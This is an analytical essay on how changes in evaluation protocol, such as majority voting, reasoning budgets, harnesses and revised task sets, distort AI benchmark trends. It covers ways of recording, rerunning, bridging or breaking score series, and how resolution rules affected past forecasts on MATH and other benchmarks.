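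In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the acceleration began on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The estimated date may be early because the fit required the lines before and after the change to meet. If scores actually jumped and then followed a steeper line, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump. Extending the current lines backwards makes them cross in early February 2024, well inside the interval.

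The index has no term for protocol. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If a new protocol raises a score, the formula can only treat the rise as higher capability or as noise.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses each model's highest score across effort levels and other settings. A newer model may have five settings where an older one had one. If all five have the same true score and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest measured score will exceed the true score by 2.3 points on average. Reasoning budgets also differ between models. An earlier version of the data lists Claude Opus 4.5 with 32,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000, and GPT-5.2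 at "xhigh" effort.

The formula also shows how large a protocol effect would have to be to explain the 4.7-point jump. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a protocol that adds δ to them raises the score as much as δ/α points of capability would. On AIME 2024, voting added 0.4 to 0.5 to the log-odds of OpenAI's three models. An effect of 0.5 is worth 2.4 index points on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, and about 6 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks where α is 0.08. Epoch AI averages single answers in its own runs, so voting only illustrates the size of a protocol effect here. But a protocol change with an effect that large on every benchmark could account for much of the jump.

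The steeper slope is harder to explain this way. Scores rise almost 8 points a year faster than before, so the protocol would have to raise them by a larger amount each year. One possible source of this growing boost is OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more computation than the ordinary ones and make up five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data. Their lead over the ordinary versions grew from 0.3 points for GPT-5 Pro to 3.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro. But refitting the line without them only lowers the slope from 14.2 points a year to 13.2, so they explain only a small part of the acceleration.

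Longer reasoning could explain more. The index includes several pairs of related models released within six weeks of each other, one of which reasons at length:

| Model with little or no reasoning | Reasoning model | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 5.7 |
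| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 | 15.1 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen gaps are similar in size to the jump between the lines, and the Gemini gap is much smaller. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant is far larger than the jump, and GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 143.6 is close to the 143.1 that the old non-reasoning line would have reached by the model's release in May 2026. This is consistent with quick answers improving at the old rate and longer reasoning producing the acceleration. But these pairs are not true bridge models, because the developers trained the two versions differently, and GPT-5.5 Instant may also be a smaller model, so each gap combines the effects of training and token budget.

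Other measures give mixed evidence. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no external tools. These limits may have prevented newer models from benefiting from larger budgets, but developers may also have trained less for this kind of task, and only about a year of the data predates reasoning models. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, did accelerate. However, it is not independent confirmation, because the index now includes it and newer models may have had larger budgets on both.

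The timing also differs between companies. In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Epoch AI's data broadly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from July 2023 to September 2025, then by about 22 a year until June 2026. A single change in how Epoch AI tests models would probably have affected both companies' scores at once. The different dates fit better with each company changing its training or reasoning budgets at its own pace, but they don't show which of the two mattered more.

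If longer reasoning counts as part of the protocol, protocol change could therefore account for most of the initial jump and an unknown share of the faster growth since. If it counts as part of the model, the "pro" versions and the choice of the highest score probably explain only a small share of the acceleration.

The latest record may involve another kind of break, a change in the statistical method behind the index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), about 6 points above the September trend line. Epoch AI has changed the method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the 174 and the trend line may come from different versions of the index. The new method treats a score of 100% as 99.9%, and Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*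 that this choice affects the results.

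## How should a curated series be normalized?

Normalizing a score series means making its scores comparable before anyone draws a line through them. A curator, meaning whoever maintains the series, can do this in five steps:

1. Record the full protocol with every score.
2. Decide what the series should measure, and choose a protocol that measures it.
3. When the protocol changes, rerun the older models under the new one, or recompute their scores from stored answers.
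4. Where neither is possible, estimate the missing scores using bridge models.
5. Where no good bridge exists, mark a break and do not join the two lines.

A rerun measures the missing score, a bridge estimates it, and a marked break leaves it unknown. One series can use all three if its chart distinguishes measured scores from estimated ones.

### What to record with each score

| Field | What to write down |
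|---|---|
| Question set | Benchmark version and the exact questions used, including any left out |
| Model and access | Dated model name, the service or software that ran it, date of the test |
| Prompt | Full text, system prompt and any worked examples |
| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings, number of samples per question |
| Selection | Rule for choosing an answer, how ties break, whether the selector had the answer key |
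| Budget | Effort level, limits on tokens, time and steps, whether the model can see what remains, tokens actually used |
| Harness | Name and version, tools, memory, network access, number of submissions, feedback |
| Marking | Grader and version, treatment of errors and missing answers |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and standard error |
| Cost | Amount paid, with the prices on that date |
| Source | Who ran the test, who published the score, where the per-question results are |

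Some of these fields record details that seem minor but can change a score. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b through several hosting services. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort setting from the intermediary OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A record that listed only "high" effort would have been wrong, and a token count would have exposed the error.

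How evaluators handle errors also matters. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, 8 of the 48 problems hit network errors or timeouts and went straight to scoring, where they were generally marked wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, and in principle the errors could have lowered its score by up to 17 percentage points.

Few published scores come with this information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Results on agent benchmarks never included the limits on a run.

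Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside evaluator reported a score. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in a footnote or system card that nobody copied into the collection, but a curator who works from the copied score still doesn't have the protocol.

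*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared file format for this purpose, and much of the data that Reuel and colleagues examined comes from its collection. The format has few required fields, so old and incomplete results still fit. It records an unknown setting as unknown instead of filling in a default. Otherwise, a curator who reads a blank temperature as 0 may treat two scores from different settings as comparable.

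The collection also keeps conflicting scores for the same model and benchmark. Meta's LLaMA 65B has MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8%, and the 14.9-point difference comes from the evaluation harness. A curator who stored only one score might choose the one that isn't comparable with the rest of the series.

Government bodies have begun to publish guidance on the same subject. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on a draft for voluntary use. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out reporting principles for all evaluators, from model developers to government agencies.

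### Choosing what the series measures

In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It says evaluators should always mark every model's answers in the same way. How strictly they should standardize prompts and settings depends on their aim, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do.

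For a score series, three aims are common, and each requires different things to stay fixed:

| Aim | Keep fixed | Allow to vary |
|---|---|---|
| What a user gets from one request | One attempt, the product's normal settings and tools | Length of reasoning within those settings |
| What a given budget buys | Cost limit per question | Reasoning, sampling and selection within the limit |
| The best result any system can reach | Questions and marking | Everything else, fully recorded |

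A series of best results includes protocol changes by design, so part of any rise may come from the harness or the number of samples. Its title should therefore refer to systems rather than models.

Using "the same protocol" can mean applying the same rule to every model or giving every model the same setting. Epoch AI gives every model an empty system prompt but uses each developer's default temperature, which may differ between models. The record therefore needs the actual temperature as well as the rule.

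Cost should have its own column because two systems with the same score can differ greatly in price. On CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose agents, Batzner and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in the Codex and OpenClaw harnesses, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On CORE-Bench Hard, the Claude Code harness cost less than CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Claude Code raised accuracy for one model and lowered it for the other, so no fixed correction for the harness would work there.

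If costs are recorded, a curator can draw a separate line for each price limit. Suppose the best system of 2025 scores 60% at $8 per task, and two systems released in 2026 score 60% at $1 and 70% at $20. These results give three correct lines: with a limit of $10, the series stays flat at 60%; with no limit, it rises by 10 points; and with a limit of $1, it goes from no qualifying system to 60%. The record should include token counts as well as dollars, because prices change after the test.

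### Recomputing scores from stored answers

A curator who has every sampled answer to every question can often recompute a score without running the model again. With 64 samples per question, the curator can use Chen and colleagues' estimator to calculate pass@k for any k up to 64. To estimate the score for a vote over fewer samples, the curator can draw smaller sets from the 64, take the vote in each and average the results.

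For example, suppose five samples gave the answers 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, and 12 is correct. A single sample is right 60% of the time, and a vote over all five is right. There are ten ways to choose three of the five samples. The answer 12 has a majority in seven of them, and in the other three all the answers differ. If ties are broken at random, the vote is right in one of those three on average, so a vote over three samples scores 80%.

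A curator can recompute best-of-n scores in the same way if the file includes the selector's rating of each sample. All of these conversions can only go from more samples to fewer, because eight stored samples do not determine what 64 would have produced.

A published percentage can't replace these files. Suppose two models each answer every question correctly 40% of the time. The first model's wrong answers are spread evenly over six alternatives, at 10% each, while the second gives the same wrong answer whenever it misses a given question. Both have a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@10 of 99.4%. But if the most common answer among many samples is scored, the first model's score approaches 100% and the second's approaches 0%. A file that marks each answer right or wrong is enough to recompute pass@k, but recomputing a vote requires the answers.

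Stored answers cannot show what a model would have done with another prompt, temperature or harness. For example, averaging samples drawn at a temperature of 0.6 gives a sampled pass@1, not a greedy score.

A smaller token limit is a borderline case. If the file shows when the model reached each answer, the curator can count only the answers that came early enough, provided the model did not plan around the original limit. FrontierMath's prompt gives a limit of 1 million tokens and says the model must submit once it reaches 660,000, so cutting those runs off at 100,000 tokens would be unreliable.

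An old score can also carry over unchanged if the new protocol only raises a limit that was hidden from the model and that no old run reached. Curators can check the run logs to see whether any run reached it.

Stored solutions can be regraded if the grader was wrong, but if the problem statement was wrong, they answer a different question and the models have to be rerun. Epoch AI faced both cases in January 2026, when it corrected two faulty Tier 4 problems. For the problem with the faulty grader, it regraded the stored solutions and credited GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort levels. It reran the problem with the faulty statement on every model that had scored over 10%, and two got it right. It did not rerun models at or below 10%, so their scores could be up to 2.1 points too low.

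Errors in the analysis are the easiest to fix. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, which limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered time horizons by up to 20% for recent models and changed them less for earlier ones. Applying it only to models tested after March would have created a false slowdown in the trend.

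Per-question files can also reveal that two runs were never comparable, while average scores show only that the results differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation framework, and compared their results with the official ones. On one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different examples. On another, the Pythia model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while its answers in the new run contained text and scored low but above zero.

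### Rerunning older models

Rerunning every model is the best option when it is affordable. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on its mock AIME, and eight times on MATH Level 5, all in one software framework, Inspect. When it upgraded its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026, it retested only key models. It has since listed three smaller updates (2.0.1 to 2.0.3), which it says it does not expect to affect existing scores.

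Those notes are more useful than the version numbers. The SWE-bench upgrade and the tenfold increase in FrontierMath's token budget can both break a series, but the first moved the version to 2.0.0 and the second only to 1.1.0. A change log should therefore include the expected effect of each update on scores.

After the FrontierMath budget increase, Epoch AI reran only recent, high-performing models. This is a sensible way to save effort on a leaderboard, where readers mostly care about the top scores. But in a trend line, it leaves the early scores on the small budget and the late ones on the large budget. Rerunning two or three older models would show whether the difference matters.

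METR had a harder task in January 2026, when it changed both its questions and its software. METR (2026) describes the new version, Time Horizon 1.1. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, after METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect. Some of the new estimates differ greatly from the old ones:

| Model | Old estimate, minutes | New estimate, minutes | Change |
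|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period from 2023 onwards dropped from 165 days to 131, or about 26% more doublings per year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Because the models had not changed, the revision shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

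METR also tested the two changes separately, and for o3 it published all four combinations:

| o3's time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised the estimate by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The tasks had the larger effect regardless of which change is applied first. The estimates are noisy, but testing all four combinations is a good design for any curator who has to change two things at once.

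METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the others, some were no longer available, some were far from the leading edge at release, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new ones in what it calls a "stitched" trend. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the three earliest models were not retested, so their estimates could not change. The estimates for the two GPT-4 versions, the retested models closest to them in age, fell by 35% and 57%. If the three earlier estimates had also fallen by half, the doubling time would shorten to roughly 180 days. But they might not have fallen at all, since they depend on much shorter tasks. METR at least labels the old points so readers can identify them.

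### Linking with bridge models

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. They calculate both the old and new indexes for an overlapping period and scale one to match the other. If the old index is 120 in the overlap month and the new one is 100, they multiply every later value of the new index by 1.2, so 105 becomes 126. This method, called *overlap splicing*, removes the jump between the two indexes and keeps the growth within each.

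In a benchmark series, a bridge model replaces the overlap month. But percentage scores cannot be scaled in the same way, because they cannot exceed 100%. Voting multiplied the MATH score of Google's smallest Minerva model by 1.8, and the same factor would raise a score of 60% to 108%.

Scaling the odds avoids this. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), and multiplying them by any positive number still gives a score between 0 and 100%. On the log-odds scale, this means adding a constant δ:

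ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + δ

Here p₁ is the score under the old protocol and p₂ is the score under the new one. Both scores come from the same bridge model, and together they determine δ. A log-odds value L converts back to a score as 1/(1 + exp(−L)).

The offsets in this table are new calculations from percentages that Lewkowycz and colleagues published for Minerva and OpenAI published for its own models:

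| Benchmark | Model | One answer | Vote | Gain in points | Offset δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% | 11.3 | 0.73 |
| MATH | Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% | 15.8 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 16.7 | 0.69 |
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 | 0.49 |
| AIME 2024 | o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 | 0.54 |
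| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond | o1-preview | 73.3% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 0.27 |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 0.7 | 0.04 |

On MATH, the gain in points from voting is almost 50% larger for the biggest model than for the smallest, but the offset hardly changes. Voting roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer for all three models.

To see how well the link works, suppose only the 62B model had been tested both ways. The 8B model's score of 14.1% has log-odds of −1.81. Adding 0.70 gives −1.11, or 24.8%, close to the real 25.4%. For the 540B model, the link predicts 50.4%, and the real score is 50.3%. Adding 15.8 points instead would give 29.9% for the 8B model and 49.4% for the 540B model.

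The log-odds link also works better on AIME. With o1-preview as the only bridge, it predicts 14.3% for GPT-4o with voting and 75.4% for o1 with one answer. Both predictions are about 1 point too high, whereas adding or subtracting 12.1 points misses by 8.0 and 3.2 points, respectively.

These offsets are imprecise. The Minerva votes used 256 samples for the two smaller models but only 64 for the 540B model. If 64 samples reach only 97% of the accuracy of a much larger vote, the 540B model's offset would be about 0.76 with more samples. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct vote for GPT-4o would raise its offset from 0.41 to 0.67. The AIME data therefore can't show whether the offset is constant or grows with ability.

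A constant offset fails on GPQA. With GPT-4o as the bridge, the link predicts 80.9% for o1 with voting. This is 2.9 points too high, an error more than four times o1's actual gain from voting. Adjusting the scores for guessing does not help, since the offsets become 0.31 for GPT-4o and o1-preview but 0.04 for o1. Replacing o1-preview's doubtful 78.3% with the 74% that its subject scores suggest does not help either, because its offset also drops to 0.04 and GPT-4o's no longer matches the other two.

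Minerva's results on GSM8K are mixed. The log-odds offsets are 0.72, 0.68 and 0.94 from the smallest model to the largest. With the 62B model as the bridge, the log-odds link underestimates the largest model's score by 4.7 points, while adding a fixed number of points underestimates it by 3.6. For the smallest model, the log-odds link is off by 0.8 points and the fixed addition by 3.9.

A single percentage does not show how often the correct answer is the most common one, so the offset may not be constant. Curators should therefore check that at least three bridge models give similar offsets. They should also publish a range for each linked score, based on the smallest and largest plausible offsets.

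PaLM 540B scored 8.8% on MATH with one answer, but its score with voting is missing. Applying the three Minerva offsets would put that score between 16.1% and 16.7%. But PaLM is a different model, and its offset on GSM8K was 0.81, compared with 0.94 for Minerva 540B. A wider range of offsets, from 0.5 to 0.9, gives 13.7% to 19.2%. By this rough estimate, Minerva's lead over PaLM would be 31 to 37 points with voting, compared with 24.8 without it.

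### When to mark a break

A link is not worth using if the bridges disagree by more than the progress the series is supposed to show, or if the score to convert lies far outside the range of the bridges' scores. Scores near 0% or 100% are also a problem because the log-odds scale stretches small differences there: 99% and 99.9% are as far apart as 50% and 91%, and 100% has no finite value. If every earlier model is unavailable and no stored answers remain, the series cannot be linked, however many published scores it contains.

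In these cases a curator should end one trend line and start another. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, puts the letter "b" beside a value to show a break in a time series. A benchmark table can do the same, with a note on what changed. Nobody should calculate a growth rate across the break.

When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it did something similar and kept the old version on a separate page. Epoch's capabilities index treats the two versions as separate benchmarks, so each gets its own difficulty estimate. Models' results on other benchmarks help place both versions on a common scale.

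For the old version of Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI also adjusts for a 43% error rate in the problems. It treats 57% as the highest possible score, so a raw 40% becomes 70%. This assumes that models never got credit on a faulty problem. Where a model has scores on both versions, the index uses only the new score to avoid counting nearly the same test twice. Comparing those models' two scores separately would be a good check on the adjustment.

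METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also presents versions 1.0 and 1.1 as separate series, with a dated list of additions and corrections. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The limit comes from the task set rather than a change in protocol, but it affects the newest part of the trend, from which readers are most likely to extrapolate.

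### Who should run the tests?

Outside testing makes many of these repairs unnecessary, because one evaluator can keep one protocol for every company's models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, uses the Terminus-2 harness for all models instead of each developer's own. A company could also give a tester access before a launch and have it run both a standard harness and the company's preferred one, as ARC Prize now does with ARC-AGI-3. There is a precedent in car safety, where Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars since 1997. It has changed its tests repeatedly while warning buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

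Outside checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had scores from only one party. Among pairs with scores from more than one party, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than a 5% threshold. That share rose to 51.9% among the 181 groups where several organisations reported the same metric. How often scores disagree evidently depends on which results count as the same measurement. The threshold also doesn't account for sampling noise, so some of the disagreements on small benchmarks may be due to chance.

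The work is slow and expensive. A METR evaluation, which runs each task six times, takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but software fails, tasks need repair and people have to check for cheating. In May 2026, METR had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Batzner and colleagues estimate that redoing the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the added cost of agent tests and repeated runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper, reduced versions of an evaluation are good practice.

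Paying for the tests can create conflicts of interest. xAI paid Epoch AI for the Grok 4 evaluation and gave it computing credits, though Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept control of what it published. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. A tester funded by several companies, governments and donors would depend less on any one of them. Governments can also run tests themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process images and text.

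An outside tester can only test models it can access. Epoch AI has no runs of its own for PaLM or Gopher, which Google and DeepMind used internally, and companies often withdraw older models. METR dealt with this by testing an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview on its new tasks before the models became unavailable, although it had to use the old software.

Other curators could plan for the same problem by keeping a small panel of bridge models and saving every answer they give. The panel should include some open-weight models, since no company can withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Curators would still need to keep the software that runs these models fixed, because hosting services can change the scores of open models too. They can also keep the old harness working for a few releases and run each new model through it once, which gives the new model's score under the old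 protocol even after the old models are gone.

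## What do protocol changes mean for forecasts of benchmark scores?

Forecasters usually predict benchmark scores for a question whose *resolution rule* defines the result that will settle it. How much a protocol change matters depends on which of three targets the rule describes.

The *best reported score* is the highest result anyone publishes under any protocol, so better models and heavier protocols can both raise it.

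The *best score under a fixed protocol* rises only if newer models do better under that protocol. To forecast it, a forecaster should extrapolate from a normalized series.

The *best score at a fixed cost* also depends on prices. If the price per token halves each year, the same budget buys twice as many tokens each year. A score that gains s points per tenfold increase in tokens would rise by s × log₁₀(2), or about 0.3s, a year, even with no new model. The AI Security Institute found a gain of 9.2 points per tenfold increase on Terminal-Bench, which would mean a rise of 2.8 points a year.

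### What a mixed trend assumes

In July 2022, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt forecast the best score on MATH for 30 June 2023. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to Minerva's 50.3% in June 2022, or about 2.9 points a month (Steinhardt, 2022, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*). Another year at that rate would have brought it to 85.1%.

Voting had supplied 16.7 of the 43.4 points gained. Extending the line therefore assumes that new ways of sampling and selecting answers would add another 13 points in the following year. More votes could not have added that much, because the gain from voting had almost levelled off, but a better selector might have.

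Steinhardt settled on a median forecast of 73% rather than relying on the 85.1%. He expected progress to slow to about 60% of its earlier rate, which gave 71%, and he also listed possible sources of improvement. A better way of choosing among the model's answers than a majority vote could add up to 25 points, and he found a gain of 8 easy to imagine. He expected about 5 points from further training on more data, 4 from a better-trained base model and 3 to 5 from better written-out reasoning. He reached the 73% by combining these approaches and adjusting towards the crowd forecast on Metaculus.

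### Should protocol gains stay in the trend?

Steinhardt's question resolved on the highest score in a published paper or an official laboratory announcement. It excluded training on the test set but did not limit samples, tools or compute. Under such a rule, a score obtained by majority voting counts in full, so gains from voting belong in the trend. A forecaster who removes them starts from Minerva's 33.6% with greedy decoding and will probably forecast too low. Researchers are also likely to find new protocols, as they did with written-out reasoning, voting and learned selectors.

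Some evidence supports simple extrapolation. In a 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* But this result covers 38 questions on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, and the institute attributes it partly to slow-moving variables and unlikely events that did not occur.

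Gains from protocol changes belong in a forecast of the best reported score, but they can't be assumed to continue at their past rate, because each method eventually levels off. It is better to forecast the single-answer score and the protocol's log-odds offset δ separately, then add them on the log-odds scale.

On MATH, the best single-answer score rose from 6.9% to 33.6% over 15 months, a period implied by Steinhardt's monthly rate. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points per month, it would reach 55.0% after another 12 months. Voting added 0.69 to the log-odds of the largest Minerva model's score, and the same gain in log-odds would raise the 55.0% forecast to 70.9%.

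| Method | Forecast for June 2023 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the mixed series | 85.1% | +15.5 points |
| Extend single-answer scores and leave out voting | 55.0% | −14.6 points |
| Extend single-answer scores, then add voting | 70.9% | +1.3 points |

The errors are relative to the official result of 69.6%, which appears to be a majority-vote score. The third method's accuracy is partly luck, because its trend line has only two points and the first comes from GPT-2, which was already outdated at the time.

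The forecast should also include the chance of a new protocol. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that a better selector will add 8 points, the expected score rises by 2.4 points to 73.3%. δ can differ between models, as it did on GPQA, so a forecaster who expects a new kind of model should not simply copy the old value.

### Did the rules on MATH affect any outcomes?

The sources on these forecasts do not show that protocol changes caused the forecasters' errors, but in some cases the resolution rule changed the official result by several points.

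Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the question resolved, as Steinhardt notes in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Minerva reached that score with voting and scored 33.6% with greedy decoding, so voting accounts for 16.7 of the 37.6 points by which the forecasters missed. Without voting, they would still have underestimated progress by 20.9 points.

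A year later, the outcome depended on how the selector had been trained. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a reward model on human feedback about each step of a solution. Their system solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, disqualified the gain over majority voting because the reward model was trained on data the rules did not allow, and resolved the question at 69.6%. That was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, whereas 78% would have been at about the 64th, so the rule made his forecast slightly too high instead of slightly too low.

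The rules on tools were less clear. After GPT-4 with code reached 84.3% in August 2023, readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether the score counted. The text of his Metaculus question did not exclude calculators. One reader pointed to a restriction from early 2022, but it was in a comment under a different question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021). That question resolved at 94.8%, the score o1 reached with one answer and no code, so the dispute did not affect its result.

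In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published in 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds that at most one of seven milestones would occur by January 2026. One milestone was a score above 90% on MATH by a model or an ensemble of models, and its rules explicitly barred calculators and running scripts. They set no limit on samples or compute for MATH. For APPS, a programming benchmark, they required top-1 accuracy and explained that this excluded choosing the best of k outputs.

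o1 passed the MATH threshold in September 2024 with a single answer, so the missing rule on samples did not affect whether this milestone was reached in time. Both men had already conceded the bet in 2023. Barnett's explanation for the MATH forecast was that he had misjudged the questions. After looking through the dataset, he estimated that about 80% of the problems required no sophisticated mathematical intuition. He also noticed that nobody had fine-tuned anything larger than GPT-2 for the old record.

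In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) forecast MATH scores for 2024. The experts gave the eventual outcome a probability of 21.4%, and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%. The institute's summary describes this as underestimating AI progress, but it does not state any rules on sampling, tools or compute, or name the system that set the score.

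The probabilities weakly suggest that the institute used the 87.9% that GPT-4 Turbo reached in spring 2024 with code and several roles. Steinhardt reports that the experts' median forecast was about 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. On a normal curve through those points, a 21.4% chance of an equal or higher score corresponds to a score of about 87%, which is close to GPT-4 Turbo's score and well below o1's 94.8%. This inference is weak because it relies on only two percentiles. If the institute did use the 87.9%, the rule on tools mattered a lot, because GPT-4o's 76.6% with one answer and no code was below the experts' median.

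### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The website AI Digest asked people in late 2024 and January 2025 to forecast that year's best scores. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report 421 respondents. Epoch AI later published the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score shown | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
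| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues accepted only pass@1 scores, because programmers usually cannot check their work against the hidden tests. They rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for the o3 preview, which they understood to be a pass@5 score. But Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the later starting score, and some forecasters reasoned from it. This may have contributed to the high median forecast, although other forecasters started from 55%. Epoch AI found the overestimate slightly puzzling and thought it could be due to chance.

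The rule also left unclear whether scores obtained through best-of-n selection counted, such as Anthropic's high-compute score of 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The organisers' reason for refusing pass@5 does not apply to that score, because Anthropic's selector did not use the hidden tests, but their requirement of a single attempt would exclude it. The survey resolved at 80.9%. Counting Anthropic's score would have raised the result by 1.1 points, and the median forecast would still have been too high.

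RE-Bench had a different standard, and its starting score of 0.61 came from the best of 128 half-hour attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as chosen by the automatic grader. The organisers accepted this score because the runs cost less than paying people to reach a similar one. The final result covered only five of the original seven tasks.

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* reproduces the FrontierMath rule, which allowed tools and any general method of getting better answers, but not pass@k. The rule also capped spending on compute at what a human would be paid for the same work. The organisers did not know what OpenAI's o3 run had cost, so they estimated an eligible score of 24% and marked it unconfirmed.

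The evaluator for this benchmark also changed. The 24% was based on OpenAI's tests, while the outcome came from tests by Epoch AI, in which o3's highest score was 18.7%. Forecasts made after the o3 announcement were about 10 points too high. If the gap of roughly 6 points between the two evaluators' o3 scores also applied to later models, it could explain more than half of that error. Epoch AI treats the switch as a minor complication and thinks forecasters mainly overreacted to o3.

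The larger misses have explanations other than protocol changes. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters missed on Cybench because they failed to extend existing trends and expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores. The starting score was also out of date, because a US government institute had measured 45% for o1. OSWorld scores are hard to compare over time because the maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, but this changed the questions rather than the protocol.

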